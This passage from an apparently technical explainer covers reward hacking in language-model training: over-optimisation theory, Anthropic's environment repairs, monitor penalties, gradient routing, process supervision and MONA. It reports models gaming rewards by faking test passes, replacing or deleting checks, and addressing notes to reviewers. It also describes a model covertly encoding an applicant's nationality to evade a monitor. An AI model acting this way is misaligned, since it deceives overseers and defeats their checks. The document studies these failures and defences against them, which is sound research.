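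Over-optimisation also occurs in direct alignment methods, which train a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score and found the same curve as in reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic. Correcting for answer length, a known source of bias in preference data, did not prevent the decline and might even have made it worse.

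Rewards that a program checks can produce the same divergence. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a self-published account of training on a small budget, mentions a run whose reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

### Whether any imperfect reward is safe to optimise

Designers might hope to find a reward that is simpler than what they want but never misleading. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when this is possible. They call a reward and the true value hackable if some pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ satisfies

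$$J_{\text{reward}}(\pi) < J_{\text{reward}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ would raise the expected reward but lower the true value. If no such pair of policies exists, the reward is unhackable, so raising the expected reward never lowers the true value.

One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A reward for cleaning only the attic and bedroom is unhackable if the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it favours a clean attic over a clean bedroom and kitchen, which together are worth twice as much. Rewarding rooms of different value equally can also be safe or unsafe. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, equal rewards are safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, equal rewards favour cleaning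 the other two rooms, which together are worth only 2.5, over cleaning the kitchen alone.

These safe cases no longer hold once policies can choose at random. Suppose the repair agent's tests improve until they reject every sham patch, so that a repair earns 0.60 and both other options earn 0. Among agents that always do the same thing, the reward never ranks a worse agent above a better one. But an agent that flips a coin to choose between a repair and a sham patch earns 0.30 and has a true value of −0.175, while an agent that always reports earns 0 and has a true value of 0.10. The reward is hackable because it ranks the coin-flipping agent above the one that always reports.

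Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is almost universal. If every randomised policy is possible, a reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as true value does, or if one of the two measures is the same for every policy, which makes the reward useless. The proof assumes finitely many situations and options, and scores that depend only on the current situation and decision. Expected reward and expected true value are then both weighted sums over how often each decision occurs. Unless the two sums rank all policies identically or one of them is constant, some small change in those frequencies raises one and lowers the other.

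Looking only at policies with nearly the highest reward, or only at almost deterministic ones, doesn't help, because both sets still contain enough nearby policies for the same argument to work. But for any finite list of policies that don't all behave identically, some unhackable rewards differ from true value in a useful way.

The theorem doesn't predict that training will go wrong. With the improved tests, the earlier update rule would make repairs more common and both reports and sham patches rarer at the same rate, so true value would rise throughout. Training would never replace an honest reporter with the coin-flipping agent. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict, partly because it counts good policies that reward-driven training would never discover. They also cite earlier experiments with deliberately flawed rewards, which produced reward hacking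 in five of nine settings.

They advise limiting either the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and testing a trained policy before deploying it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a guarantee about only two policies, a trusted reference policy and the best policy under a repaired reward. Under the paper's assumptions, the repaired reward and true value don't rank these two in opposite orders. This is much easier to achieve than agreement about every policy, and it rules out a trained policy that looks better than the reference but is worse.

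### Low error on the wrong data

Optimising a reward model that is very accurate on test data can still produce a policy with large regret, measured here in true value. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (ICML 2025) calls this an error-regret mismatch. The paper proves that a sufficiently low expected error on the test data guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, realistic data exist on which a reward model can have that error and still lead to a bad policy.

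Both results can hold because the accuracy a developer needs depends on how well the data cover rare decisions. A reward that ranked sham patches above repairs would have to be wrong about the difference between them by at least 1.55. If sham patches make up 1% of the data, the average error would then be at least 0.0155, so any smaller error ensures that the reward ranks repairs first. If sham patches make up one decision in a million, the average error would have to be 10,000 times smaller to ensure this. An ordinary test set would probably contain no sham patches, so no developer could use it to measure the error that precisely.

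Training makes high-scoring decisions more common, including those that score highly only because the reward model never learned to judge them. The paper shows that similar problems remain when training penalises moving away from a reference policy.

A developer could instead trust the reward less wherever it seems uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* gives a reward less weight when several learned estimates disagree or when simulated annotators disagree. It reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents in small test environments. The method assumes that a function of this disagreement bounds the reward's error, so that large errors come with noticeable disagreement. Sham patches would violate this assumption because they pass the tests 95% of the time, so models trained on the test results would all confidently give them a high score.

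### Rare outputs with enormous rewards

A KL penalty should keep the policy near familiar decisions, where the reward model's errors are small. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail to do this when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a huge error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. In the paper, the reward is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true value and $X$ is the error.

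Take all outputs whose error is at least $t$, and suppose they have a tiny starting probability $q$. A new policy produces them with probability $1/t$ and otherwise behaves as before. This raises the average reward by about 1 or more, however large $t$ is. The KL divergence is only about

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\frac{1}{t\,q}.$$

If $q$ falls as $1/t^3$, a heavy tail, the divergence is about 0.014 at $t = 1{,}000$ and 0.00003 at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. If $q$ falls as $e^{-t}$, the divergence stays close to 1. With a heavy tail, the policy can therefore gain extra reward with almost no divergence by very rarely producing a hugely overrated output. The same method can raise the reward by any amount, including far more than 1.

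If true value has no heavy tail, these policies have almost the same true value as the starting policy, because they nearly always behave as it does. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They prove that such policies exist but not that training will find one, since other policies can also score well under the penalised objective.

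They also prove a more hopeful result. If true value and error are independent and both have light tails, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes true value rise without limit. This can fail without independence. For instance, a reward model's errors could average zero at every level of true value but be larger for mediocre outputs than for excellent ones. The highest scores would then go mostly to mediocre outputs with lucky errors, and more selection would stop improving quality. The repair example has no heavy tails, since every reward is 0 or 1, but its error is not independent of true value, because the tests are most wrong about the worst decision.

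To see which problem occurs in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and one also scored 16,000 texts written by a language model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one test on random tokens was ambiguous. The researchers also searched for sequences with extreme rewards. A policy that used the highest-scoring one they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence over 13, but its average reward would rise by only about 0.03.

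Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the falling gold scores in OpenAI's experiments. Kwa and colleagues think that the reward models' errors in those experiments depended on answer quality, so that optimising for a high score favoured features that made answers worse. They couldn't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones, or that a better search would find more extreme scores.

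Developers can remove heavy tails by capping the reward, but a cap can create a new error. A share-trading agent whose rewards are capped, for example, receives the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one, so it has no reason to distinguish them.

Limiting optimisation also discourages improvements, because the penalty applies to every departure from the starting policy. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour in AI systems, some of them discoveries and others exploits. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that broke a convention taught to every beginner, and some onlookers thought the operator had made a mistake. The move helped win the game, and players now study such moves. A strong penalty for departing from human play would have discouraged it. Dharna and colleagues argue that the same optimisation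 produces both breakthroughs and exploits, so limiting it to prevent exploits also prevents some breakthroughs.

### Repairing environments at Anthropic

Developers can also correct the reward during training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company did this for Claude Mythos Preview. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning after it saw signs of reward hacking. The model had started leaving notes for "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that never mentioned one. It was also adding excessive disclaimers and caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty.

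Anthropic restarted from a version of the model saved before it had learned these habits, and changed the environments that had produced them. Restarting alone would have achieved little. Returning the repair agent from update 100 to update 30 would raise its true value from 0.05 to 0.49, but with the same tests that value would fall back to 0.05 after another 70 updates.

By spring, Anthropic was building training environments faster than it could check them. Automated reviewers examined every environment before and during training, but a person had to rule on each flagged environment, and new problems appeared faster than staff could fix them. Anthropic also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because the model might learn to hide what it is thinking.

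In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the underlying software, set a common specification for rewards and environments, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review before training used it again. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of the environments in the production mix. Some of these had impossible tasks or faulty configurations rather than opportunities for reward hacking, so the share of hackable environments was smaller than the share flagged.

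The checks still missed some flaws. Human reviewers also sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer. Anthropic has since begun tightening its rules for dismissing warnings.

Anthropic suspects that this work prevented more serious misbehaviour, and notes that a model it deliberately trained on hackable environments behaved far worse in simulations. The lower rate of rewarded cheating in the later Mythos 5.1 is consistent with that, but the models differed in too many ways to attribute the improvement to the repairs. This account also comes from Anthropic itself, with no outside audit of the environments.

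### Penalising the hacks that a monitor finds

Repairing environments by hand is slow, so developers might prefer to have a monitor flag and penalise hacks automatically during training. This works well if the monitor's misses are random. If it catches 90% of sham patches, whatever they look like, and those earn nothing, a sham patch's expected reward falls from 0.95 to 0.095, and training makes sham patches rarer.

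Now suppose the monitor catches the same share but always misses one kind of sham patch, which makes up a tenth of the total and still earns 0.95. From the starting policy in the table, and with the same updates, sham patches as a whole would have become as common as repairs after $\ln(60)/0.035 \approx 117$ updates without the monitor. The undetected kind alone becomes as common as repairs after $\ln(600)/0.035 \approx 183$ updates, a delay of only 66. From then on, the monitor would report few sham patches even though they were at least as common as repairs.

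Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, produced this failure in a language model. They trained Qwen3-8B on Countdown, a number puzzle in which the model must combine a list of integers into an expression that equals a target, using each integer once. The model returned one function containing its solution and another that tested it, and earned full reward if the solution passed that test. It could therefore cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed, deleting the check on which integers it had used, or changing the problem to an easier one.

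After the researchers trained the model on example solutions, it cheated in 4.7% of attempts. When they then applied GRPO with no safeguards, it learned to replace the test on most attempts. They next added a monitor that detected every replaced test but no other form of cheating, and penalised whatever it flagged. The model stopped replacing tests altogether, so anyone relying on the monitor might have concluded that it no longer cheated, but it deleted the check on the integers in about 26% of attempts. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

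Beigi and colleagues propose looking for the cause of reward hacking rather than individual cases. Their method reconstructs a reward function from differences between the trained model and the starting one, then identifies the features that raise that reward on known hacks. In their tests, it identified hacking features with over 90% precision. But it needs examples of each kind of hacking, so it could also miss a kind that nobody has noticed.

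Gradient routing uses the monitor to choose which parameters each update changes, and leaves the reward unchanged. Ward and colleagues freeze the original model and add two small sets of new neurons to each layer, called the retain adapter and the forget adapter. Both are active while the model attempts the training tasks. Each update changes both adapters unless the monitor flags the attempt, in which case it changes only the forget adapter, at double strength. After training, the researchers delete the forget adapter, hoping to remove the cheating with it.

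A flagged hack earns as much as an unflagged one, so the model gains nothing by switching to hacks that the monitor can't detect. The researchers also train the retain adapter by itself on other tasks, in this case programming problems that don't allow the same cheating, to make sure it works well alone.

In the Countdown experiment, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were active. After the researchers deleted the forget adapter, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero. On a version of the puzzle that made cheating impossible, the model's success rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training, similar to the best alternative methods. When the researchers instead trained both adapters on every attempt and then deleted one, the model still cheated in about 22% of attempts, so most of the reduction in cheating came from the routing.

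Undetected forms of cheating didn't spread even before the forget adapter was deleted, probably because GRPO rewards an attempt only for scoring higher than other attempts at the same problem. Once the model often earns full reward by replacing the test, another way of cheating adds little. This can't be the whole explanation, because in some smaller experiments the model did use undetected forms of cheating throughout training, and deleting the forget adapter still reduced them. The adapter may have learned something general about cheating, but Ward and colleagues found only weak evidence for how that would happen.

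They repeated the comparison in six simple environments with SmolLM2-135M, a very small language model. In one, the model answered questions and earned extra reward for adding words such as "actually" or "indeed" to its answers about colour. The monitor recognised every rewarded word except "indeed", and a model trained with penalties learned to say "indeed" consistently. In all six environments, penalties reduced the detectable hacks but left high rates of undetectable ones, while gradient routing reduced both.

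They also tested routing in a larger model, Qwen3-32B, but trained it to imitate recorded programming work instead of using reinforcement. Half of the recordings contained reward hacking, and the researchers labelled only a fifth of those. They then told the trained model to cheat on 99 new tasks. It never cheated, while the untrained model and one trained only on honest recordings each cheated on about 30% of tasks. But a model that won't cheat when a user asks it to is also failing to follow instructions, and most methods differed little when the models weren't asked to cheat. The experiment used one training run per method.

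Gradient routing also has drawbacks. Some of what the model learns about doing the task honestly may end up in the forget adapter and be lost when that adapter is removed, and the method often did worse on the intended task than penalties did. If the model starts to cheat on every attempt, it produces no honest work to reinforce. In two of the six small environments, task performance fell almost to zero without separate training of the retain adapter. In a version of Countdown where only half the prompts allowed cheating, gradient routing was also matched by a simpler method, which adds an instruction inviting the misbehaviour during training and removes that instruction afterwards.

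Ward and colleagues deliberately chose environments and monitors where penalties fail, so their results don't show how often penalties fail in practice. Their monitors followed simple rules with fixed blind spots, and their reinforcement-learning experiments covered single answers and models of up to 8 billion parameters. A language model used as a monitor might make less predictable mistakes. Gradient routing would still depend on the missed hacks resembling the ones the monitor flags, because the forget adapter can't remove a kind of cheating that the retain adapter has learned separately.

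## Which step gets the credit, and judging decisions instead of outcomes

A code-repair agent may read forty files, run a dozen commands and edit three functions before the tests return a single number. Only some of those steps affect the result. The problem of working out which ones is called credit assignment, and the usual methods for training language models on outcomes do little to address it.

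### One number for every step

The probability of a whole attempt is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so its logarithm is a sum. If an attempt has advantage $A$, the policy gradient therefore changes the parameters by

$$\eta\, A \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The same $A$ multiplies every term. When the tests pass, the update makes the decisive edit more likely, but it also makes the agent more likely to read an irrelevant file or make a bad change that it later reversed. When the tests fail, the update makes the good steps less likely along with the bad ones.

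Much of the misplaced credit cancels over many attempts. Suppose four of eight attempts pass, so that each advantage is 1 or −1, and the agent runs a useless command in four of the eight. If three of those four happen to pass, the command gets an average advantage of 0.5. In another group it may get −0.5, and over many groups its average approaches zero. A harmful step's average becomes negative, but this can take many attempts to show. If a step lowers the pass rate from 70% to 60%, the update still reinforces it in 60% of the attempts that contain it. It takes about 180 attempts with the step and 180 without it before the difference in pass rates reaches twice its standard error. If the step lowers the pass rate by only one point, it takes about 17,000 of each.

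A learner can assign credit more accurately by training a second network, called a critic, to estimate the expected return from each intermediate situation. Each step then gets credit for how much it changed the estimate. GRPO has no critic, which reduces the compute it needs, but it gives every step in an attempt the same advantage. A good critic predicts the reward more precisely but doesn't correct flaws in it. If sham patches pass the tests, the critic will give credit to the step where the agent stored the expected answers, and the update will reinforce that step more efficiently.

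### Skinner's pigeons

B. F. Skinner published the classic case of misplaced credit in 1948, in *"Superstition" in the Pigeon*. He put eight hungry pigeons in cages where a feeder appeared at regular intervals, whatever the birds did. Six of them developed habits so distinct that two observers could agree on how often they occurred. One bird turned anticlockwise about the cage, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums. Skinner thought each bird had happened to be doing something when the food arrived, and that the food strengthened that action, making the bird more likely to be doing it when the food next arrived.

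Linear reward-inaction, one of the simple rules described earlier, would behave just as Skinner proposed. If food follows every action, the probability $p$ of choosing A doesn't change when averaged over many learners, but each reward moves an individual learner's $p$ until it gets stuck near 0 or 1. With step size $\alpha$, each reward multiplies the expected value of $p(1-p)$ by $1-\alpha^2$. With a step size of 0.1 and a start at 0.5, at least five learners in six will choose one action more than 99% of the time after 500 rewards, and chance determines which action that is.

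Later researchers doubted this explanation of the pigeons' behaviour. In 1971, John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the experiment and recorded what the birds did throughout each interval between feedings. The birds' behaviour varied more early in the interval, but most ended up pecking as the food became due. Early in training, the birds had usually had their heads in the feeder opening when the food came, yet pecking replaced this even though the food had not been following pecks. Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that the behaviour came largely from what pigeons naturally do when they expect food. Accidental pairing does not explain why different birds converged on the same action.

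So the experiment is weak evidence about how pigeons learn, although the mechanism Skinner described does occur in some learning rules. Subtracting a baseline from the reward removes it in this extreme case, because a constant reward then reinforces nothing. When rewards vary, useless steps can still become more common by chance, and harmless ones are not consistently discouraged.

### Flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer

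Language models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the reward depends only on the answer, the update reinforces whatever reasoning came before a correct answer.

Suppose a model makes 500 attempts with careful reasoning, which gets the right answer 90% of the time, and 500 with flawed reasoning, which gets it 50% of the time. Grading by the final answer rewards 450 careful solutions and 250 flawed ones. If a developer then trained another model to imitate the rewarded solutions, about 36% of its training examples would contain flawed reasoning.

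Comparing each reward with the average helps. The average reward is 0.70 and the standard deviation is 0.46, so GRPO gives each right answer an advantage of about 0.65 and each wrong one about −1.53. Flawed reasoning is right half the time, so its advantage averages −0.44, while careful reasoning averages 0.44. The update therefore makes flawed reasoning less likely overall, even though it reinforced that reasoning 250 times.

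Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proved the general version. (This is a different group from the one that tested misled evaluators.) If careful reasoning makes up a share $p$ of attempts and succeeds at rate $a$, flawed reasoning succeeds at rate $b$, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward, then in large groups the average advantages are

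$$A_{\text{careful}} = \frac{(1-p)(a-b)}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{flawed}} = -\frac{p\,(a-b)}{\sigma}.$$

The speed and direction of the change depend on $a-b$, the gap between the success rates of careful and flawed reasoning. Under the update rule used earlier for the sham patches, careful reasoning goes from half of all attempts to 99% in about 115 updates if flawed reasoning gets the right answer 50% of the time, and in about 920 updates if it does so 85% of the time. If flawed reasoning succeeded as often as careful reasoning, the updates would not favour either, and if it succeeded more often, it would replace careful reasoning.

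The theorem assigns all flawed reasoning a single success rate, $b$, but a model can be wrong in many ways. A shortcut that reaches the right answer 95% of the time gains on careful reasoning from the start, even while flawed reasoning as a whole declines. Wen and colleagues expect $b$ to fall during training as spurious patterns disappear, but it could rise, because the flawed methods that survive longest are those that most often reach the right answer. They accept that their assumption can fail, and that training may then strengthen a bias that happens to give correct answers.

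### Marking the steps

Process supervision avoids the problem by judging each step, whereas outcome supervision judges only the final result. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among solutions with the right answer, how often at least one step was wrong. The second measure matters when, for example, the reader is a student, who needs correct steps and can't tell from a right answer that a step is wrong.

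Both kinds of supervision gave similar error rates on final answers, and outcome supervision needed far fewer labels. Getting the steps right required either process supervision or a learned reward model that imitated it. The best methods lowered the final-answer error from the previous best of 16.8% to 12.7%, and the error rate in the reasoning behind right answers from 14.0% to 3.4%. Some of the reward models that imitated process feedback were trained only on final answers, so outcome labels can carry information about steps when a model generalises well from them.

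In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI found that judging steps had a clearer advantage on harder problems. They paid people to label steps as correct, incorrect or neutral in solutions to MATH, a collection of competition problems, and gathered about 800,000 labels. They trained one reward model on the steps and another on final answers, then had each pick the best of 1,860 solutions to each test problem. The model trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the model trained on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer.

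The two large models had different training data, so the researchers also ran a smaller comparison on identical solutions, using the large process-trained model in place of human labellers. Process supervision did better than outcome supervision at every amount of data, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. For outcome supervision, using the large model to label whole solutions worked noticeably better than checking the final answer. The researchers think the MATH dataset exaggerates this weakness of answer checking, because so many wrong solutions to its problems reach the right answer.

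Lightman and colleagues used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions. They didn't reinforce a model with the step scores, so they didn't test how reliable those scores remain when a model is learning to raise them.

### Whether answer-only rewards improve reasoning

By 2025, developers were training models at large scale by rewarding correct final answers, and the question was whether the reasoning improved too. Wen and colleagues proposed CoT-pass@k, a stricter version of pass@k that counts a problem as solved only if at least one of $k$ attempts has both the right answer and correct reasoning. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of the same model trained by reinforcement learning on maths problems with integer answers. A smaller model checked each chain of thought several times.

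On ordinary pass@k, the starting model caught up with or overtook the trained one, as Yue and colleagues had found. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed well ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. The 2025 result is more convincing because the problems appeared after the starting model's training data ended. The trained model's lead was much less apparent on MATH-500 and another set of competition problems, and it showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

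This seems to conflict with the valid reasoning that Yue and colleagues found in the starting model's solutions to hard GSM8K problems. Differences between the benchmarks may explain much of the conflict. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so even a model guessing uniformly at random would have a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. GSM8K problems are also easier, so a right answer there is more likely to come from sound reasoning.

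The judge model is the weakest part of the evidence. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand and reported results under strict and lenient voting rules. But repeated votes by one model don't remove a consistent bias, such as one towards the trained model's style.

To see when the reasoning improved, they also trained a model themselves. The share of right answers that had correct reasoning rose from the earliest steps and kept rising. On easy training questions, nearly all answers were right after 180 steps, but a substantial fraction of the solutions still had flawed reasoning. GRPO-style training would produce this, because the model stops learning from a question once every attempt gets the right answer, even if some of the reasoning is still flawed.

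Correct reasoning may also have nothing to do with how a model reached its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) tests this by cutting off a model's chain of thought at successive points and forcing it to answer. If the model is as likely to give its final answer after the first few words as after the full chain, the rest of the reasoning didn't affect the answer. The paper also removes the answer from the reasoning and has another model work out the answer from what remains, with and without seeing the question. If the two results differ, the written reasoning was not enough to determine the answer.

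They trained Qwen2.5-3B with answer-only rewards on 40 kinds of puzzle and problem. Accuracy generally improved, but the reasoning's influence on the answer decreased on 19 tasks, and its sufficiency for the second model decreased on 17. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. On one matrix puzzle, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate results.

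Yu and colleagues then trained models to answer immediately, without any reasoning. On the tasks where both measures had ended up low, these models did about as well as those that reasoned, with final accuracies about 5 points apart on average. On the tasks where either measure was high, the models trained with reasoning scored about 18 points higher. So where the model could learn the answers directly, the reasoning was like the useless command in the repair agent's attempts. It came before a rewarded answer and shared the credit, and the reward didn't depend on whether it made sense.

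These were small models, and many of the tasks involved puzzles rather than the mathematics on which Wen and colleagues saw improvement. The findings are consistent if answer-only rewards improve reasoning mainly when the answer depends on the reasoning. In the formulas above, $a$ and $b$ are nearly equal for a model that can produce the right answer before it starts to reason.

Two remedies worked in these experiments. On eight tasks where both measures had been near zero, Yu and colleagues trained the model to imitate worked explanations from a stronger model, with the final answers left out, before starting reinforcement. With 64 explanations, the second model's results agreed about 65% of the time, against less than 10% without them, and accuracy also finished higher. The other remedy was to add one of the two measures to the reward, which improved the reasoning without lowering accuracy.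 A model rewarded this way could raise its sufficiency score just by copying the question into its reasoning. To test for this, the researchers removed restatements of the question. They still saw gains, which are the main basis for their confidence in the method.

### Who marks the steps

Human labels for every step are expensive, so researchers have looked for other sources. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a method called Math-Shepherd, which has a model continue from each step many times and scores the step by how often the continuations reach the correct answer. This assigns credit more precisely than a single reward for the whole solution. But it still judges steps by outcomes, so an erroneous step gets a high score if the model usually recovers from it. *LeanPRM* instead uses labels from the proof checker Lean to train a model that checks proofs written in ordinary language.

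A learned judge of steps also has the weaknesses of other reward models. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that such judges bring back opportunities for exploitation that answer keys had removed. It proposes having a program check each step against fixed rules about its inputs and outputs. These checks are hard to fool but cover only what the rules can express. The paper also notes that in tasks such as browsing or office work, it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, so researchers estimate the action's value from the eventual result.

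DeepSeek tried learned step rewards early in its work on R1 and gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, reports that DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was right. DeepSeek also thought that a model-based step reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining the reward model would complicate the work. One company's abandoned experiments can't show that hacking is inevitable, though *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the company also saw hacking with its learned reward for helpfulness, and that this could lower performance on complex reasoning.

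Even accurate scores for each step may not prevent unintended behaviour, because ordinary reinforcement learning adds the scores up. An agent can learn to take a step with a slightly lower score if that step makes a much larger reward possible later, including a reward it doesn't deserve.

### Acting on approval

Paul Christiano proposed a different basis for choosing actions in *Approval directed agents*, a 2014 essay on Arbital. His agent, Arthur, has an overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each action after considering it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. Arthur doesn't aim at any outcome of his own, so an action's consequences affect his choice only as far as Hugh would take them into account.

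Christiano thought that agents guided by an overseer's approval of their actions would fail more gently than agents with goals. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from the people who might correct it. If an apathetic overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent only does careless work, which people would soon notice. Christiano allowed an exception for an overseer who approved of actions that concealed the mistake.

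Hugh's ratings also have to reflect how bad each mistake is. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to whichever action is best and 0 to the others, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. Hugh could prevent this by giving a very low rating to crossing a bridge that collapses and only a slightly reduced one to unnecessary caution. Otherwise, approval would have the same weakness as the share-trading agent's capped reward, which did not distinguish a loss from a disaster.

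An obvious objection is that Arthur can't use abilities that Hugh lacks. Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both of them, so at chess he plays moves that Hugh thinks are good. Christiano replied that Hugh can be much more capable at judging the work than at doing it. Arthur predicts the rating Hugh would give after a long time with computers and assistants, and Hugh need not give most of these ratings. Hugh could also judge small decisions, such as which lines of play to examine, and many small decisions that he understands might add up to a system more capable than he is. In *Learn policies or goals?*, Christiano put most of his hope in letting Hugh consult another approval-directed agent, so that each generation of agents helps people judge the next.

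Approval ratings are also scarcer than data about cause and effect. Christiano expected a good learner to need only a few ratings to confirm that overseers approve of actions that lead to what they want, and to learn the rest by observing people. He was less sure whether such an agent would end up pursuing goals internally as a way to predict approval, which he considered probably the most important question to study next.

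### MONA

Researchers at Google DeepMind turned the idea into a training method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, change what the learning rule counts. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on the return, which includes later rewards. MONA trains it on

$$r^I_t + r^A_t,$$

where $r^I_t$ is the action's immediate reward and $r^A_t$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. After each action, the overseer assigns this score without observing what the action leads to. The update for that action uses no later reward. The agent can still learn long plans, but the foresight behind them has to come from the overseer.

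The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action sets up a later one to earn a reward that neither could earn alone. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in three environments and compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning given the same rewards for each step.

In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote a program, which the tests judged. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but had no instruction to score how much of the task they covered. The score for the tests counted a tenth as much as the score for the program. With made-up values, the incentives look like this:

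| Tests the model writes | Score for the tests | Tests the program then passes | Total reward, ordinary training | Reward for writing the tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 60% | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Trivial | 0.8 | 100% | 1.08 | 0.08 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they make the second step easy, while MONA slightly favours thorough ones. The experiment, with ten runs of each method, fit this pattern. Ordinary training produced high measured rewards, simple tests and programs that did badly on separate, high-quality tests. MONA earned less measured reward but produced better programs. The researchers had prompted the model to program badly at the start, so that training had something to improve, and they think this affected learning in subtle ways.

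In the second environment, the model rewrote simulated loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text whether to grant each loan. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched cash flow only 70% of the time.

With ordinary training, the model learned to pass on the applicant's nationality covertly. It described the same finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and this tone influenced the second step. It scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality, and almost never triggered the monitor. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, its performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA reached roughly the best score possible without knowing the nationality,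 and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

The monitor may have had little to do with this apparent evasion. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid the information in its tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

The third environment was a small grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the agent should earn only one reward. With a long enough planning horizon, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and push both boxes in, but with a horizon of one step it did not. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, they could find a horizon that gave good performance without the agent blocking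 the camera.

Whether MONA works depends on where the approval comes from. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made from the rewritten text. The model again learned to encode nationality, because the approval now included the outcome. Approval depends least on outcomes when the overseer asks whether an action would help her finish the task herself, and somewhat more when she judges its value for whatever the agent does next. If she waits for the real result and scores the action by it, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. Step labels based on sampled continuations, as in Math-Shepherd, depend too much on outcomes for MONA.

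MONA does not address single actions that look better than they are. In the programming environment, the model sometimes still stored the expected outputs in its program, so the researchers added a penalty for long programs. They argue that hacks within one step are easier to detect than hacks spread over several steps, provided each step is small enough to judge.

### What the overseer can't foresee

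An agent trained with MONA doesn't learn strategies whose point the overseer can't see, even if they are good. Farquhar and colleagues say that such an agent would find it difficult or impossible to learn a move like the one by AlphaGo that surprised onlookers in 2016. They intend MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate, and don't recommend it for current systems, whose reward hacking people can usually detect and correct.

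They also give theoretical reasons why an agent trained this way can outperform its overseer. If the approval for an action equals the return the best policy would go on to earn, optimising one step at a time produces the best policy. If it equals the return a human expert would go on to earn, the agent does at least as well as the expert by the measured reward. To outperform the expert, it only needs to find, at each step, an action that would leave the expert better placed than the expert's own choice would. Both results assume that the overseer estimates these returns correctly, which is the difficult part.

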